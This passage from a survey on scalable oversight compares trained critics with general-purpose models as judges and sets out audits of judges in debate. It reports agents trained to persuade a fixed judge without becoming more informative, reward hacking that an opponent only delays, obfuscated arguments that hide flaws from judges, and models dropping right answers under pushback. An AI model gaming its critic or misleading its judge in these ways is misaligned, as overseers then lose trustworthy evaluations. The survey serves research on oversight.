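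The critic's tie with GPT-5 on ProcessBench also doesn't show that the critic is as good at finding errors in harder work, because ProcessBench evidently no longer separates strong models from middling ones. GPT-5-nano, the smallest and cheapest model in its family, scored 82.1 there, only 2.5 points behind GPT-5, but it was 25 points behind on JudgeBench.

Xu and colleagues also trained FARE-20B further on 15,000 pairs of programs, then tested it on judging the quality of test cases, a hard task on which gpt-oss-120B scored only 32%. The general FARE training, on 2.5 million examples, had raised the base model's score by 11.7 points. The extra round raised it by another 10.5, so a modest amount of data close to the task helped nearly as much as the general examples.

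### Rivals from 2026

The newest general-purpose rivals in a published comparison appear to be those in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from July. Experts with doctoral-level training marked 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and graduate problems, located the errors and explained them. These are the results for four prompted models:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
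|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

Models that were good at writing proofs were not always good at rejecting invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at proving the undergraduate theorems, but it accepted more than 60% of invalid proofs, about as many as the much weaker Intern model.

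Kong and colleagues then trained the Intern model as a verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 proofs that models had repaired with the experts' corrections. They included the repaired proofs because a verifier trained mostly on flawed proofs would learn to reject too many. Another model set the reward by comparing the verifier's analysis with the expert's. In use, the verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On a held-out set, it scored 82.1 on a measure that balances accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones. Kong and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed GPT-5.5.

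This is the strongest published case of a small trained critic beating a leading general-purpose model at judging reasoning, but the score is for the whole procedure, including the requirement that the critic accept a proof eight times. That requirement would make any lenient critic stricter. If Claude's readings were independent, it would accept an invalid proof all eight times only 2% of the time, and a valid one 75% of the time. Real readings repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it would require no training. The verifier was also trained on proofs of problems from the same benchmark. The paper describes the test proofs as held out, but the verifier may have seen some of the test problems during training.

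Ospanov and colleagues (October 2026) report a less favourable result. They had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into correct olympiad proofs so that each proof would lose a chosen number of marks, then fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on the altered proofs. With a reference solution and marking scheme, agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the 27-billion model. Without these aids, both stayed below 0.1. Two experts who graded a sample of proofs altered in the same way agreed at 0.78. The training data even included the six problems used in the team's human-graded test.

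They also improved the 27-billion-parameter model without training it. The model writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair those cases are, rating the promising ones more often. On the human-graded proofs, agreement rose from 0.33 with a single attempt to 0.57. That isn't directly comparable with the fine-tuned model's 0.47, because the fine-tuned model ran with its reasoning mode off and the paper labels its results as coming from synthetic samples. Still, it suggests that extra computation can raise agreement as much as fine-tuning, at least when the grader has a reference solution.

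Nobody seems to have tested a trained critic against the strongest models of late 2026. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are a reason not to assume that newer models will be good critics just because they are better at math. But a lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't guarantee a lead over its successors, and a developer would have to retrain the critic on a newer base model to keep up.

### Where training wins and where general ability wins

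Specialised training has worked best when the critic's task closely resembled its training data and the base model was small. Examples include the proof grader's 13-point gain, FARE's 10-point gain at finding wrong steps, and the Self-Play Critic, which outperformed a distilled R1 model of the same size on mathematical steps. Training also helps correct a specific bias, such as accepting nearly every proof or any lone consultant's argument, though a stricter rule for accepting answers may fix part of the problem without training.

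General-purpose models have done better than trained critics when the subject differed from the critic's training, or when the critic needed to know the answer in order to judge it. The proof grader did worse than o4-mini on undergraduate problems, and FARE did worse than GPT-5 on pairs of hard answers. Critic-RM improved on its own baselines but still scored below a prompted Gemini model on reasoning.

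Debates favour training in that their format is fixed and the debaters' tricks recur, but they also call for general ability because the questions are supposed to be ones that nobody has labelled, often in new subjects. Which matters more probably depends on what the critic can see. If only the debaters can read the source text, practice at weighing quotations helps more and knowing the subject helps less. For mathematics or code that the critic can check for itself, the evidence from proofs suggests that a stronger general-purpose model is the safer choice unless the developer has expert labels for the same kind of problem.

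A developer can also combine a trained critic with a general-purpose model. Huang and colleagues kept the half of the fine-tuned JudgeLM's verdicts that had the highest confidence and sent the rest to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four tests was 77.5%, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone, with half as many calls to GPT-4. This saves money without losing much accuracy only if the critic has low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. A new kind of debater could cause it to make errors with high confidence, and those verdicts would not be sent to the stronger model.

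## Checking a critic before relying on its scores

An accurate critic is useful only if its scores improve decisions. Suppose five agents vote on each question and a developer weights their votes by the critic's scores. On 100 labelled questions, the weighting turns a wrong result into a right one eight times and a right result into a wrong one four times. The critic has raised the system's accuracy by four percentage points. If the agents nearly always agree, even an accurate critic will add almost nothing.

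More can go wrong when another model reads the critic's written criticism and makes the final decision, because that model may ignore a good objection or repeat a bad one.

### When criticism helps a judge

Elasky and colleagues studied this with five pairs of models, using only prompts to assign the roles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer. A second copy of it, the reviewer, argued for or against the answer. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

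Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine which programs are correct. The other two pairs worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact correct new grid. In the consultancies used for comparison, the stronger model defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Reviewer's lead over judge alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge's checking rate, consultancy → debate |
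|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +19 | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +16 | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +12 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −6 | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The leads and gains are in points of macro-F1. The leads are calculated from the paper's error counts and compare the reviewer's verdicts with the verdicts the judge gave after seeing only the problem and the answer.

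The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt. The gains in the first three pairs came mainly from the judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers for the Qwen judge, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. The experiment might not have detected a gain of less than three to five points in the last two pairs.

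Elasky and colleagues think debate needs both a judge that checks objections instead of just repeating them and a reviewer that is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The submitted program accepted some totals that no tree can have. On its own, the Qwen judge checked the sample inputs and one trivial case and approved the program. After the reviewer objected that the program's lower limit was too low, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

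The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The reviewer pointed out that a program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the right output was 1. The judge replied that the program had a special case for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The checking rates in the table come from Claude Opus, which read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. No person checked these labels, and each rate has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The fall for gpt-oss is much larger, from 67% when the judge saw the answer alone to 16% when it saw only the reviewer's opening criticism.

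General ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems by itself and gained almost nothing. Being better at checking answers than at producing them doesn't explain it either, because this was true of the stronger model in every pair.

But five pairs are very few, and Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. Neither condition held in either of the pairs that didn't benefit, so we can't tell how much each one matters. Both puzzle pairs benefited, so it's also hard to separate the effects of these conditions from those of differences in the tasks and models.

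In the three pairs that benefited, one criticism was usually enough. The judge gave the same verdict after the reviewer's opening criticism as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping there cut the cost of the programming test from $58 to $21, excluding the cost of writing the answers. Giving the judge more to read doesn't by itself explain the gain. When the team used a second consultant instead of a reviewer on the two Qwen pairs, macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points in one and fell by 5.6 in the other.

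### An audit on labelled answers

A developer can make the same comparisons before using a trained critic to advise a judge:

1. Collect answers from the agents the system will use, on the questions it will face, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Ask the judge for a verdict on each answer without the critic.
3. Record the critic's own verdicts on the same answers.
4. Ask the judge again, this time with the criticism.
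5. Compare macro-F1 and both kinds of error, then read some of the judge's explanations to see whether it tested the objections.

Here is the audit for two of the pairs, with the paper's error rates scaled to 1,000 answers:

| Pair | Who decides | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | Judge alone | 170 | 47 | 0.66 |
| | Reviewer | 72 | 35 | 0.86 |
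| | Judge with one criticism | 79 | 34 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss | Judge alone | 130 | 37 | 0.79 |
| | Reviewer | 173 | 30 | 0.73 |
| | Judge with one criticism | 149 | 32 | 0.77 |

To get the first macro-F1, note that about 737 of the 1,000 Qwen answers were right. The judge accepted 690 of these and rejected 93 of the 263 wrong answers. The two F1 scores are

$$F_{\text{correct}} = \frac{2 \times 690}{2 \times 690 + 170 + 47} = 0.86, \qquad F_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{2 \times 93}{2 \times 93 + 170 + 47} = 0.46$$

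and their average is 0.66.

The Qwen reviewer passes the audit easily. The gpt-oss reviewer accepts more wrong answers than the judge does alone, so the developer should leave it out. If a critic instead does much better than the judge, but the judge doesn't improve after reading its criticism, the developer could try another judge or prompt, or use the critic's score directly.

In the pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 was within about three points of the reviewer's. A judge that copied the reviewer would score much the same, so the developer can't tell from macro-F1 whether the judge is checking the reviewer's work. Copying may be fine if the developer trusts the critic, but then the judge is unnecessary. A judge meant as a safeguard needs a harder test, such as false objections to right answers. The developer can write these and count how many the judge rejects.

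Critics also raise false objections without being prompted to. The reviewers objected to a correct answer in 1% to 2% of puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of programming debates. One reviewer skipped a step while tracing a correct program, then repeated the same faulty trace after the program's author pointed out the omission.

Telling the judge to be more sceptical doesn't reliably improve its verdicts. The original prompt told the judge to trace the code for itself and to treat the author's defence as biased. In one case, the Qwen judge overruled an author and a reviewer who were both right, claiming a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. Removing the sceptical instructions raised this judge's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts in the wrong format.

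The audit also needs repeating when the judge changes. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the debaters, the score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while in debate it stayed at about 0.83. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.3, even though the reviewer hadn't changed.

A few hundred labels are enough to detect a large benefit but not a small one. With 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for Gemini's 14-point gain ran from 6 to 23 points. With nearly 1,000 programming problems, the team could reliably detect gains of about three to five points.

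The labels may be wrong, which can make a critic look mistaken when it is right. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers from 30%, when it saw only the answer, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced the problem to faulty task descriptions and tests. One description said that a range of dates included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test required nine. A later automated evaluation flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. If the critic and the judge both contradict a label, someone should recheck the label before counting both as errors.

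### Agents that learn to please the critic

An audit tests the critic on agents as they are now. If a developer then trains those agents to raise their scores, the agents may learn to exploit quirks of the critic that have nothing to do with sound reasoning.

Arnesen and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama 3 model to persuade their fine-tuned judge, one as a debater and the other as a consultant. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The team continued the exchange from each speech, then used preference training to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge stayed fixed throughout.

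| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, before → after | 31% → 67% | 36% → 50% |
| Change in the judge's accuracy | +4 points | No clear change |
| Change in quoted words | +96% | −70% |
| Correlation with win rates under GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

A debater's win rate is how often it beats other versions of itself from the same training run, while a consultant's win rate is how often the judge believes it.

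The consultants became more persuasive without becoming more informative. The judge went from believing the consultant in about 36 of every 100 consultancies to about 50. If the judge's accuracy didn't change, the consultant was right in around seven of the extra 14. The consultants also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. They used fewer quotations, but the fall was barely significant.

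The last row of the table reports a test of whether the agents had learned something that worked on only one judge. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained, judge the same versions of the debaters and consultants. The debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, but the consultants' success carried over much less.

That is good evidence that the debaters weren't just exploiting the trained judge. It is weaker evidence that their arguments were sound, because GPT-4o and the trained judge are both OpenAI models and could share weaknesses. The rise in accuracy matters more, because accuracy is measured against known answers.

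An opponent probably helps by making rhetorical tricks less effective. An unsupported claim looks weaker beside a speech with evidence, and if repetition works equally well for either side, neither debater gains an advantage when both use it. But in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, an opponent only delayed reward hacking.

Stronger debaters might also use obfuscated arguments, which hide a flaw in so much complicated reasoning that the judge can't find it and the opponent can't easily point to it. In a forum comment, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, argues that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect this problem. He hopes for more experiments with people and more data sets designed to test for it.

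Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their dispute is broader than whether a weak judge can score stronger debaters, but a plan for overseeing superhuman AI would have to get that right.

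A developer who uses a critic's scores as rewards should also score the agents with a second critic, preferably from another model family, whose scores are not used in training. If the agents' scores rise with the first critic but not with the second, the agents have probably learned the first critic's quirks. If both sets of scores rise, the developer still needs fresh labelled answers to rule out a weakness that the critics share.

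### Scoring in several rounds

A critic that rescores an agent's reasoning after reading the agent's reply may change its score simply because the agent objected. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions from five collections. They paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model, choosing cases so that the first answer was right about half the time. In one version, a user replied to the first model with the other model's reasoning. In another, the first model was shown both answers side by side and chose between them.

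Seven of the eight models switched more often when the opposing reasoning came as a reply than when they saw the answers side by side. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, switched 65% of the time after a reply and 41% side by side. GPT-4o mini was the exception, switching 38% of the time after a reply and 46% side by side.

The team also tried shorter replies. These are averages over the eight models:

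| How the opposing answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 points |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 points |
| Reply with only the answer, in neutral wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 points |
| "The answer should be X" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 points |

The assertion in the last row persuaded the models most often, although it gave no reasons. A model could reasonably treat it as an instruction, so the figure may exaggerate how easily an argument would sway the model. But the quality of the reasoning seemed to matter too. In a sample of 319 replies with full reasoning, another model graded the replies that changed a model's answer as better argued, on average, than those that didn't.

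Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and ask it to evaluate the competing answers. The same approach makes sense for a critic. After each round, the developer can put the whole exchange into a new prompt, with neutral names for the speakers and without the critic's earlier score. In Bilgin and colleagues' system, an answer wins if it leads in two successive rounds, so scoring each round this way would make the second score a better check on the first.

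Each model in the experiment was reconsidering its own answer, so the experiment didn't test critics reading debates between other agents. A new prompt may also not be enough. The Qwen3-4B judge read complete transcripts, but adding the later speeches barely changed its error rate. It switched 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way, so it seems to have become more willing to accept answers whether or not they were right.

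### Signs of failure in use

Once the critic is in use, a developer can keep labelling a small sample of new transcripts and look for the following signs. The numbers in the examples are invented.

- The critic agrees with the last speaker. To test for this, score each transcript with and without the final speech, and separate the cases where its speaker was right from those where the speaker was wrong. If the speech raises the speaker's score by 0.20 when the speaker is right and by 0.18 when the speaker is wrong, the critic is mostly rewarding the last word. Where both sides spoke at once, reversing the order on the page should leave the scores unchanged.

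- The critic prefers length or quotations. Compare its accuracy when the right side wrote more with its accuracy when the wrong side did. If these are 90% and 60%, and the two cases are equally common, the overall figure of 75% hides the problem. The same comparison works for quotations, but quoting more can be a good reason to win, as it may have been for the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained. A stricter test is to add genuine but irrelevant quotations to a losing speech and see whether its score rises.

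- The judge stops checking. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge's checking rate collapsed while its macro-F1 hardly moved, so accuracy alone would have missed the change. A developer has to read some explanations, or have another model read them and a person check a sample of its labels.

- Scores drift as the debaters change. Keep a fixed set of old transcripts and rescore it regularly. If those scores move, the critic has changed, perhaps because a provider has updated the model behind it. If they stay the same but the average score on new transcripts rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the labels show whether the agents have improved. If their answers are still right only 60% of the time, they have learned to please the critic, and the developer should stop rewarding them with its scores until it has been retrained and audited again.
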